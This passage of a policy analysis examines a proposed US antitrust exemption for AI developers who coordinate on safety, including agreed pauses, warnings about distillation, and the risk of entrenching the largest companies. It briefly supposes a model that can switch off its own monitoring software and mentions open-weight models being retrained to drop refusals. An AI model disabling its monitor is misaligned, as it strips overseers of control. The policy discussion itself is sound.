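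Before a coordinated delay begins, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need the Department's approval or a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The Department must keep the notice secret and may use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction and, if so, to pursue it.

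The attorney general could get an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. A pause by American developers might increase them if it let a less careful foreign company take the lead. But the attorney general could not stop a sincere pause on the ground that it harmed customers too much. The bill also would not require a finding that a less restrictive agreement would fail, which the attorney general must make under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Just Security, whose writers advised the bill's sponsors, argues that its safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The companies' burden of proof is a serious safeguard, but secret notices would make it harder for customers to learn that they had a case.

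### Sharing signs of distillation

Current law probably allows the leading developers to exchange details of accounts they suspect of copying their models for a Chinese company, and the Justice Department could say so in a letter like the one it sent to CyberPoint. The bill would remove more of the doubt, because it names systematic querying designed to copy a model as a form of unauthorized access and, unlike the 2015 cybersecurity act, does not exclude customer lists.

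The bill covers the potential for copying as well as proven cases, and it covers copying by anybody if that creates a substantial risk of, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon. This makes it less of a problem that developers may not know who is behind a false account and that many Chinese AI companies are private.

The developers' own commercial interest is a harder problem. Copying costs them revenue, so a plaintiff would argue that security was not their exclusive purpose. They could answer that the bill protects preventing such copying as a purpose, even if they also profit from it. A court would probably accept that answer if the developers shared only what they needed to identify copiers. If they also shared what each customer paid, the exemption for sharing would not cover the pricing information.

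Good guidance would do almost as much as the bill for this exchange. It would do much less than the bill if the developers also agreed to cut off the suspects. The bill's exemption for sharing excludes boycotts, but the developers could give notice and argue that the bill's exemption for delays covers their refusal to serve the suspects as a limit on use. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that argument.

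The bill would also protect an agreement to offer new models only to trusted partners at first. Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model this way, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Just Security suggests that restricting access jointly could delay Chinese copies, but it cites a forthcoming report, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Giving the government longer access

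A 2026 executive order asked developers to voluntarily let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Officials had reportedly considered 90 days. Suppose three developers think 30 days is too short to find a dangerous biological capability, but each fears losing customers if it alone waits for 90, so they promise each other to wait 90 days.

That promise delays three products by two months, and a plaintiff would call it an output restriction. Under present law, the developers could reduce the risk by dealing with the government separately. An agency could publicly ask every company for 90 days, and each could decide for itself. If each company agreed only on the condition that the others did, the arrangement would start to resemble the one in *Toys "R" Us*, with the agency passing assurances between them. Guidance could explain which arrangements are lawful, but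 it could not protect companies that entered an unlawful one from lawsuits by their subscribers.

Under the bill, the three developers could openly make the promise to each other after giving notice. The notice would have to describe a specific risk, but a longer review is partly meant to find dangers nobody has thought of. Naming biological weapons and loss of control would probably be enough if the government really tested for them.

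A developer whose model was two months behind its rivals' would also gain commercially from the wait. If its executives had discussed that advantage in writing, the company might lose the exemption even though the review was useful. The bill would therefore help here, but the exemption would be least certain for the company that had the most to gain from the wait.

### Pausing after a failed safety test

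A developer might find that its new model can switch off the software that monitors it. Under a standing agreement, it would tell its rivals, and all of them would stop training similar models until they knew how to prevent this. Customers would have a strong antitrust case against such a pause under current law.

The bill would change the result if the companies gave notice and proved their purpose. It would also make it easier for a pause to be both reliable and lawful, because the companies would have no reason to hide the agreement. Inspections, a defined start and a safety threshold for resuming would help them prove that the agreement was for safety.

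The exclusive-purpose test would also encourage companies to keep a pause narrow. If the danger came from one training method and they stopped all training, a plaintiff could argue that much of the pause served some other purpose. But the bill might still cover a broad slowdown. Self-improving AI is one of the listed risks, and developers could argue that every more capable model increases that risk. The bill sets no time limit, so a court might accept the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Or it might find the danger too general for a notice that must describe a "specific" risk.

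| Agreement | Present law with good guidance | Under the Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharing signs of distillation** | Probably lawful | Exempt if the companies prove their purpose |
| **Jointly refusing suspected copiers** | Risky | Possibly exempt after notice |
| **Giving the government longer access** | Risky if rivals promise each other to wait | Exempt after notice, if they prove their purpose |
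| **Pausing after a failed test** | Probably illegal | Exempt after notice, if they prove their purpose |
| **General slowdown** | Very probably illegal | Uncertain |

### Whether the defense would reassure a lawyer

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the company must raise it and show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. Judges seldom dismiss a case at the start on a defense that depends on what executives intended, so the plaintiffs would usually get the company's internal messages, and the company would have to pay for much of the lawsuit before it could win.

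The defense would add little in court for a simple warning about a flaw. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must prove harm to competition, which is harder than it would be for the company to prove its purpose. The company could still rely on that ordinary defense under the bill. The bill would be more useful to a researcher who wants to call someone at a startup about a deceptive model. Existing statutes do not clearly protect such a call unless the two companies already have an agreement. Under the bill, a lawyer could tell all the company's researchers in advance that they may discuss only the six risks, and only for security reasons. The bill would protect the caller, but the startup would also need internal controls to be protected when it received the information.

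For an agreed delay, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections shows what the burden of proof could mean. Its delay cost subscribers $144 million, or $432 million after trebling, and it stood to gain $10 million from safer models. Suppose its lawyer puts the chance of losing a lawsuit at 30% today and 5% under the bill. Leaving out legal fees, the expected losses are:

- Present law: 30% × $432 million = $129.6 million
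- The bill: 5% × $432 million = $21.6 million
- The bill, if it also limited damages to the actual loss: 5% × $144 million = $7.2 million

The bill removes five-sixths of the expected loss, but the lawyer still advises against the delay. The probabilities are invented, and a developer that expected to prevent a much larger accident would go ahead with the delay. But the example points to a weakness in the bill, which gives no protection to a company that fails to prove its purpose. That company owes treble damages, whereas the joint research act limits damages even for companies that lose.

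The lawyer might also worry that if Congress created a way to exempt delays, a judge might be less willing to excuse a company that had not used it. A company might, for instance, have thought a three-week wait during a joint test was too minor to need a notice. The bill does not expressly rule this out. Even so, most lawyers would rather defend an agreed pause with the exemption than without it. They would insist on a written record of the danger, a clear end date or safety threshold, and no discussion of sales.

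### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters also tried to pass an exemption faster by adding it to the defense policy bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so legislators often attach measures that might never get a vote of their own. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations.

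Neither that measure nor the Schiff-Banks bill appears to have become law by 5 December 2026. Senators could in principle revive the exemption in the final defense bill. Otherwise, the Schiff-Banks bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). That does not clearly help or hurt the bill, which has sponsors from both parties. But any law would ordinarily need President Trump's signature, and his administration has been hostile to the companies' request for an exemption.

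### Legal duties in place of agreements

If Congress ordered every developer to stop training any model that failed a certain test, each would have to stop whether or not its rivals had promised to. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution. Such a law would also bind developers that wanted to stay out of a private agreement. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November wanted AI regulated in advance, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the dangers themselves.

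The Supreme Court confirmed in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986) that obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Landlords argued that a city's rent limits were price fixing because every landlord had to observe the same ceiling. The Court held that there was no agreement for section 1 to prohibit, because the city had imposed the ceiling on its own and the landlords had merely obeyed.

State legislators have to write laws that permit such coordination carefully. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a California system in which wine producers set resale prices and the state enforced them without reviewing them. A state law that told AI developers to decide among themselves how fast to progress might fail for the same reason. A law that set the limit itself, or had an agency set it, would be much safer. Congress has more freedom because it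 can change federal antitrust law itself.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, two months after asking for a waiver, Amodei published an "early outline" of possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control of the pace at the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

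*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary by a writer who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, describes how the legislation would work. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would check models for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks, and the government could block a release or a training run. Outside evaluators would work within the companies, much as bank supervisors work within banks.

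Amodei had considered limiting the computing power used for research to control the pace. He now prefers to stop models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards, which rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that combining this approach with the power to block training comes close to a license to train.

The speed limit would slow the use of new models to build their successors. Anthropic has adopted a version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and it may lengthen the wait. In a hypothetical case where each model takes 60 days to produce a better one, the wait would lengthen each cycle to 74 days and cut the number of new models a year from about six to five. If a cycle took seven days, the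 wait would triple it to 21 and cut the number from about 52 to 17. A fixed wait therefore has a much larger effect once AI is improving itself quickly, which is the situation Amodei fears.

Anthropic can impose the wait on itself without an exemption, and if Congress imposed it on every developer, they would not need to agree on it. Developers would need an exemption only if they promised each other to wait. Under Amodei's other proposals, government tests could replace an agreement to pause after a failed test, and evaluators inside each company could replace inspections by its competitors. Legal duties would be a weaker substitute for developers sharing information directly. Amodei wants developers to disclose serious incidents and give the sensitive details to evaluators or regulators, but an official may take days to pass on a warning that one engineer could give another by telephone.

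On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay that Parekh contrasts with Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards improved, but they specified no role for government or means of enforcement. Only an exemption could clearly protect an agreement among companies to adopt such limits. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. The *Buist* plaintiffs, who had hardly any conduct to point to when they sued, will probably cite that pause, but they would still have to show that it was part of an agreement.

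### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) lists the four layers of control each company agreed to: internal monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

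The Accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that keeps such a promise has no legal duty to do so, so it cannot argue in its defense that the law required its conduct.

The Accord's published terms contain no antitrust protection, and the president could not have created any just by signing it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had jointly bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known of and approved the program. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity because they had not used the formal approval procedure Congress had established. Today's formal procedure is section 708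 of the Defense Production Act, and there are no reports that the administration used it for the Accord.

The companies probably do not need antitrust protection for most of what they signed. Each promised to monitor and audit its own models, and none promised to delay anything or let a rival decide when it may sell. A plaintiff would struggle to show that independent audits had raised prices or made AI worse. Federal enforcers would also find it awkward to challenge commitments that the president signed.

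The regular meetings carry more risk. Discussing how to detect a dangerous capability is much like other work on common standards. But if the companies agreed at a meeting not to release any model with that capability, they would be restricting output, and a subscriber or a state could still sue despite the president's signature. The companies would be safer if they kept minutes, invited antitrust lawyers and left each company free to decide whether to adopt the standards.

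### Slow, outdated and captured rules

One objection to relying on legal duties is that Congress may not create any in time. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted his complaint that legislation "moves very slowly". Felstead wrote the same month that nothing suggested such a law was imminent. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

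An exemption also requires legislation, however, and the Schiff-Banks bill has so far made little visible progress. An exemption would be faster than a regulator mostly after it passed. Developers could notify the Justice Department and begin a pause the same day, while a regulator would first have to hire experts, write rules and probably defend them in court. This is a reasonable argument for an exemption as a stopgap, but it assumes that developers would use it. An exemption only permits them to pause, and a company that thought it could win the race might decline to join.

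Rules may also fall behind the technology. A test written in 2027 may miss the dangers of 2029, and a 14-day wait may prove far too short or pointless. The capability thresholds Amodei prefers would partly address this problem, because an agency could revise them without a new act of Congress. But someone would still have to measure the capabilities, and a bad test could block a safe model or pass a dangerous one. Developers could change their own agreement faster, whether to correct it or to weaken it when compliance became expensive.

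Critics also doubt that a law would serve the public if the leading companies helped design it. *The Patriot Post*, a conservative site, asked who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposed (*Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’*, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A license to train models could be expensive, and the companies with the most lawyers and the best relations with the regulator would get one most easily.

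In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) attacked it as comprehensive government control of computing. A strict mandate might therefore burden the largest companies and still give officials more power than many people would accept.

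Legislators and regulators usually have to make rules in public, where smaller companies can object and courts can review the result. Under the Schiff-Banks bill, notices would be secret, and only the parties to an agreement would write its terms. Capture is therefore easier to detect in a public rule, but it may be harder to undo. Customers can sue over a private agreement and win if the companies fail to prove that they made it for safety. If the same companies persuade Congress to pass a self-serving rule, antitrust law protects them for lobbying for it and obeying it, and their customers can only try to get the rule changed.

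## The risk that an exemption would entrench the largest companies

An exemption for exchanging warnings would probably do little to shield the largest AI companies from competition, and it might help some small ones. An exemption for agreed delays would be more dangerous, because the leading companies could use it to protect their positions while believing they were acting for safety. The danger would be greatest if other rules also made it hard for new companies to catch up.

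The fifth premise of the argument for an exemption is that it would do more good than harm. The harm critics mention most is entrenchment, in which leading companies keep their position because others cannot challenge them rather than because customers prefer their products. An exemption could contribute to entrenchment through slowdowns, common standards, or information-sharing groups that exclude some competitors.

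### Slowdowns and the order of the race

Leads in AI have been short-lived. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the country had at least five frontier developers and that every week one of their models overtook another on some benchmark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). A developer that falls behind in such a market can recover with its next model, but if all the developers agree to stop developing new models, the one in the lead at the time will keep it.

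A slowdown can also ease the pressure on prices. Suppose that companies A and B each have ten million subscribers who pay $20 a month, and that B is about to launch a better model. A would have to cut its price to $15 to keep its customers. If B waits a year instead, A collects an extra

10 million × $5 × 12 = $600 million.

If company B holds back a model, it gives up customers it might have won from company A, so it will want something in return, most obviously A's promise to hold back its own next model, which might have taken customers from B. Both companies could then profit from the pause even if they did no safety work during it.

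A pause might instead lower prices. If nobody launches anything new, the existing models may become more alike, and companies that cannot compete on quality may compete harder on price. This depends partly on how well they can predict each other. Executives who meet regularly to supervise a pause will know a good deal about their rivals' plans, and each may conclude that a price cut would only start a price war. No exemption now under discussion would permit an agreement on prices, but companies can legally keep prices high without one.

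The terms of a slowdown matter at least as much as its length. Suppose that company C is six months behind the leader.

| Terms of the slowdown | C's position after six months |
|---|---|
| Every developer stops training for six months | Still six months behind |
| No developer may pass the leader's present level for six months | Roughly level with the leader |
| A developer may pass that level only with matching safeguards | Depends on who can afford the safeguards |

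A halt preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability removes it. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November resemble a ceiling, and Amodei's capability thresholds resemble the last row of the table. Neither proposal would simply lock in the companies' current ranking, though the thresholds would favor a company that already spends heavily on safeguards.

The usual weakness of a cartel is that companies outside it are free to catch up. If only the leading developers paused, a close follower could use the time to overtake them. A new company probably could not, because it would first need enormous sums for computing power and staff. The leaders would therefore worry mainly about a few existing rivals, and would have a reason to bring those rivals into the agreement or hold them back.

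### The cost of common standards

Some safety costs do not depend on a company's size. Suppose that a standard requires every developer to spend $50 million a year on evaluators, secure facilities and reports:

- Revenue of $10 billion: $50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.5%
- Revenue of $100 million: $50 million ÷ $100 million = 50%

The larger company could cover this with a small price rise, while the smaller one might have to stop developing its own models or sell itself to a competitor. Any fixed cost is a hundred times larger relative to revenue for a company with a hundredth of the revenue, but this matters much less if the standard is cheap. At $5 million a year, the smaller company would pay 5% of its revenue and could probably carry on.

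Revenue is an imperfect measure of what an AI startup can afford, because one that has raised $2 billion from investors can spend $50 million even if it sells almost nothing. A standard could also apply only to models above a certain capability, which would spare most small companies. Shared tests can also lower small companies' safety costs. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, argues that small developers often lack the resources to build their own evaluation tools, so shared, open tools help them compete with the largest companies. The firm also opposes any guidance that would let large companies entrench themselves by abusing the standard-setting process. Both positions are reasonable, since the effect on small companies depends on who writes the standard and whether the tools are free.

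A company can also gain from a standard that requires what it already does. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to mandate testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted. Anthropic has already paid for much of this work, so the requirement would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing. But any company that took precautions before the law required them would have the same advantage, so the advantage is a poor reason not to require a good precaution.

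An exemption matters less for the problem of fixed costs than for slowdowns, because developers can already write voluntary standards under current law, and a small company can ignore them. A standard becomes a barrier when companies cannot sell without meeting it, usually because a government requires it or because suppliers and large customers insist on it. Choosing regulation over an exemption therefore wouldn't avoid the problem, and might make it worse. An exemption would add to the problem mainly if it let the leading companies enforce their standard against outsiders, for example by jointly refusing them computing power.

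### Companies outside the group

Developers in an information-sharing group learn about new attacks first. A startup outside the group may discover a flaw only when somebody exploits it, after members have fixed the same flaw in their own systems. Customers may then treat membership as a sign of quality, and the startup loses sales for a reason unrelated to its engineers' skill.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than a thousand newspapers that shared their news. Its rules barred members from giving that news to outsiders and let each member obstruct a direct competitor's application to join. The Court held that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though newspapers outside the AP could buy news from other agencies. The AP could still reject applicants, but not to protect its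 members from competition.

A badly written exemption could take that remedy away from AI companies. The Schiff-Banks bill would keep most of it, because its exemption for sharing information does not cover boycotts. A startup could still sue if it could prove that its rivals had kept it out because it competed with them. Its case would be much weaker if they had simply never invited it, since antitrust law seldom requires companies to help a competitor. Members can also have good reasons to keep a group small, since each additional company that knows about an unrepaired flaw might leak it.

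An exemption might reduce the danger from this mechanism. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a formal channel for warnings, which SpaceXAI and the startups lack. Just Security argues that the Schiff-Banks bill would also protect those smaller developers, "whose current routes for collaboration on security risks are even more limited". A Google researcher who may call anyone about a dangerous flaw has less reason to call only the companies that Google already has a contract with. However, an exemption would not require anyone to call a startup.

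### Carmakers, electrical conduit and boilers

One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption partly because of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The expert gave no examples, but three well-known disputes support the point in different ways.

The first is the 1969 case against the carmakers over smog. In 1955 the large US carmakers had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls with one another free of charge, which they presented as a public service. The Justice Department alleged that the arrangement was meant to end competition over pollution controls, since a company that invented a better device would have to hand it to its rivals. It also alleged that the carmakers had agreed to fit new devices only on a common date. According to the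 complaint, they told California officials that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory a year earlier, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled without admitting any of this, so the case proves less than people sometimes claim. But it suggests that an agreement to cooperate on safety can make products less safe, because companies that share every improvement have less to gain from making one. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* make a similar argument. Huamani reports their view that a competitive market allows for responsibility and genuine progress, and quotes their lead attorney's warning against leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". The carmakers' case also shows why outsiders matter. If the suppliers had needed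 the carmakers' permission to sell their devices, California might have waited another year.

The Schiff-Banks bill does not cover air pollution, but an exemption with the same structure might well have protected the carmakers' exchange of patents and test results, at least if they could prove a good purpose. It should not have protected the common dates, because postponing pollution controls increases pollution. However, the carmakers could have said they needed the time to make the devices reliable, and the Justice Department would have needed their internal records to prove otherwise. Similarly, AI developers might agree to introduce a new safeguard only when all of them had it ready. They could describe this as a common standard, though the slowest developer would set the date.

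In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel and plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, fought over market share while publicly debating safety. Opponents of plastic conduit argued that it might give off poisonous fumes when it burned. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit for use in buildings. Allied Tube alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

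A jury found that Allied Tube had subverted the association's process without breaking any of its rules, and awarded a maker of plastic conduit $3.8 million before trebling. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of liability. The objection was that one side had bought the votes used to settle the question of danger from fumes. That question was a proper one for the association to consider, and some of the opponents may have believed the danger was real.

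An AI version could concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Just Security points out that users can cheaply retrain such a model to answer questions it was built to refuse. Developers that sell access to their models and keep the weights secret therefore have a real safety argument against publishing weights, but they would also profit if their competitors had to stop. If they filled a standards committee with their own staff to get a rule against open weights, the Schiff-Banks bill would probably not protect them, because reducing a listed risk would not be their exclusive purpose. A company whose executives wrote down only the safety argument would be a harder case, because it might be able to prove in court that reducing the risk was its exclusive purpose, even though the rule would have the same commercial effect.

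*Hydrolevel* (1982) involved far fewer people. A manufacturer's executive used an engineering society's letter against a boiler device made by a competitor, Hydrolevel, which had just won an important customer from the manufacturer with that device. The letter cast doubt on the device's time delay. Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a customer and got the society to send a clarification, but its reputation did not recover, and it later sold its assets for scrap value.

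No exemption discussed in 2026 would have protected that scheme once the facts were known. But Hydrolevel learned of the scheme by luck, and it was out of business long before it won its lawsuit. AI developers judging each other's safeguards could do the same kind of damage with a few sentences about a startup's unusual method. A court could punish them years later, but that would be little help to a startup that had already run out of money. An exemption would make this worse only if it discouraged such suits or made them harder to win. A safety defense would give a defendant one more argument against a plaintiff with few lawyers.

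### The Antitrust Modernization Commission's advice

Congress created the Antitrust Modernization Commission in 2002 to review the antitrust laws. In its 2007 report, the Commission advised Congress to grant exemptions rarely. It observed that an exemption usually benefits a small group, which therefore lobbies hard for it, while the cost falls on many consumers who may each lose too little to notice.

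The Commission wanted supporters of an exemption to show that the conduct could expose them to antitrust liability, that they needed the exemption to reach a specific social goal worth more than the benefits of competition, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve that goal. If Congress was still persuaded, the Commission said, it should consider limited protection, such as letting plaintiffs recover only their actual losses. Congress should also set an expiry date and have the FTC report on the exemption's effects before renewing it.

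By this test, the case for exempting warnings about flaws is weak, since companies can probably exchange them lawfully already. An exemption for agreed delays easily meets the first requirement, because most such agreements are probably illegal. Its supporters would have more trouble showing that nothing less restrictive would work, since Congress could order a pause itself or keep the companies liable for actual damages, as the joint research act does.

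However, the test gives too little weight to lawful conduct that companies avoid out of caution. That caution was the main reason for the cybersecurity exemption of 2015. For example, one researcher might never warn another, even though the warning would be legal. Such conduct carries a low enough risk of entrenchment that Congress could reasonably be less strict about it than the Commission advised. That leniency would be hard to justify for delays, which could harm customers much more.

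Some of the Chamber's experts shared the Commission's doubts about Congress. One wrote that there was "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions", and another feared that short-term politics would shape the text of an exemption. The only expert prepared to accept an exemption thought explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance because "otherwise, we risk a slippery slope", a concern the others did not address. If companies are going to coordinate anyway and officials informally tolerate it, a statute with clear limits may protect competition better than no statute.

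### Officials and critics in 2026

The first official reaction to Amodei's request came three days after his essay. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. According to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), he thought the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that everyone should be deeply suspicious of the combination.

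His point about combining an exemption with strict entry rules is the best argument any of the critics made. If incumbents may slow down together but others can enter freely, a competitor can overtake them. If regulation keeps others out but antitrust law still applies in full, the incumbents have to keep competing with each other. Customers lose both protections when the two policies are combined. Between his September and November essays, Amodei asks for something close to this combination, with permission for some conversations between rivals and legal requirements that every frontier developer would have to meet. The argument is weaker against an exemption for warnings alone, because that would not slow anyone down.

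Two Republican senators objected to an exemption on the same day, at a hearing with the director of the FBI. According to *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026), relaying a Politico report, Josh Hawley of Missouri refused to exempt "a small group of three or four of them" so that they could collude, and called them the most powerful companies in the history of the world. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that a company about to destroy the world should stop. He accused AI executives of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status" and keep innovators from challenging them.

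Hawley's objection applies much more to a broad exemption than to a narrow one. Permission to exchange details of an attack would not let three or four companies collude on anything their customers care about. Cruz's advice to stop is reasonable for a company that fears its own next model, but it does not address the companies' claim that stopping alone would only let a rival go first. The advice also fits poorly with accusing a company of seeking a monopoly, since a company that stopped would leave the market to its competitors. Cruz presumably meant, however, that he did not believe the warnings.

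The Trump administration later also accused the companies of trying to entrench themselves. Law360 reported in October that the administration had called their bid "moat-digging". Investors use "moat" to mean a lasting barrier that protects a profitable business from competitors. Law360's headline attributes the phrase to the administration as a whole, not to a named official. The administration was criticizing the request for a broad exemption, which most deserves the criticism.

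President Trump himself made nearly the opposite complaint about regulation. Huamani reported that he asked why industry leaders would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules strict enough to bankrupt the leaders would not entrench them. The two complaints are compatible only if they concern different rules or the leaders have misjudged their own interests.

Even Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse in the *Washington Monthly*, do not want companies to stop talking about safety. Their article proposes a way to structure such talks until Washington provides what they regard as real leadership. Their position is less extreme than the word "ruse" suggests, because they think the talks can be useful without the immunity.

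Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic would revise them if they hindered the company. He adds that Anthropic boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". That is suggestive, though a company could also believe it needs money to keep any influence over a dangerous technology.

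Karpf is more persuasive about the outside evaluators who would verify the companies' promises. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that the money to pay evaluators that much would have to come from people invested in Anthropic, and that if they earned a fifth of it, many would soon apply to work there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at Enron, and thinks bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. In an agreed slowdown, somebody has to decide when the danger has passed, and an evaluator who hopes to join one of the companies may be slow to report that a profitable pause has gone on too long.

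### What a slowdown would cost the leaders

Supporters of an exemption can reply that a slowdown would be an expensive way for the leading developers to protect their business. These companies have told investors to expect rapid growth, which depends on better models. They would also lose some of their lead to competitors that had not joined. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the leaders stopped for six months and their competitors did not, most of that lead could disappear.

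It might not disappear so quickly in practice, because some followers advance by training on the leaders' outputs. When the leaders stop, these followers would still catch up with the existing models, but might find it harder to go further because they would have nothing better to copy. American customers may also be unable or unwilling to use Chinese models for sensitive work, which would leave that part of the market to the leaders.

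This reply shows that a long, general slowdown would be a poor business plan for companies that face strong outside competition. It is less convincing for a short pause that includes every close competitor. Cartels also give up sales, because they gain more from the higher price. A developer about to lose its lead has more to gain from a pause than one about to take it. If a company proposed a pause just after hearing that a rival's next model was better than its own, its losses from slowing down would not be evidence of good faith.

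A second reply is that a carefully written exemption leaves little room for abuse. Just Security points to the Schiff-Banks bill's restrictions on the purpose of agreements, its burden of proof and the Justice Department's power to seek an injunction. These safeguards would probably catch a cartel that used safety as a disguise. The carmakers would have struggled to prove that they agreed on common dates to reduce smog, and Allied Tube would have had to explain why it recruited a sales director's wife to vote on a safety code. Antitrust enforcement would also continue against conduct outside the exemption, and officials as suspicious as Ferguson would not want to overlook it.

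These safeguards mostly concern the companies' intentions, but even a well-intentioned agreement can entrench the largest companies. Four developers might sincerely agree to halt training for a year because they feared losing control of their models. The halt might also keep a fifth company, which had joined reluctantly, permanently in fifth place. The bill would not let the attorney general stop the agreement merely because it protected the leaders from competition. A rule that the agreement be no broader than the danger requires, like the one in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, would address this problem more directly.

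### Small companies and their lawyers

Fixed costs also support the other side, because legal advice costs roughly the same for a small company as for a large one. If a joint project needs $500,000 of legal work, that is 0.005% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 0.5% for one that earns $100 million. A startup with several such projects may decide that none is worth the expense. Andreessen Horowitz argues that unclear rules may leave small companies no rational choice except to give up useful collaboration, while large ones carry on. Its main evidence about large companies is that they kept working together after the agencies withdrew their guidelines. For example, Microsoft adopted Google's standard for connecting AI agents in 2025.

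The argument is sound, though one example from a firm with an interest in the matter does not establish how much startups have lost. It means that leaving the law unchanged may also favor the leading companies. Google can pay lawyers to approve a call to OpenAI, but a startup with one overworked lawyer may not seek approval, and so may never join the conversations in which larger companies learn about new dangers.

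Clearer law would help a startup, but the Schiff-Banks bill might not be clear enough. Large companies could more easily maintain the internal controls it requires and prove their good faith in court. Guidance with plain examples, or a simple statutory permission to report listed dangers, would probably help a startup more than a defense it would have to prove at trial.

Small companies have good reason to support an exemption for sharing information and to oppose one for agreed delays. Receiving a warning is almost no burden and may save a small company's business. If the leading companies agreed to a delay, a small company that kept working could benefit, but one that depended on them for computing power or access to their models might feel it had little choice but to join.

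### Motive and effect

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had won the support of both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists' sincerity did not stop the bootleggers from profiting. Likewise, someone may propose an AI exemption out of sincere concern for safety, but other supporters may have different motives, and the exemption could still raise prices or make it harder for new companies to survive.

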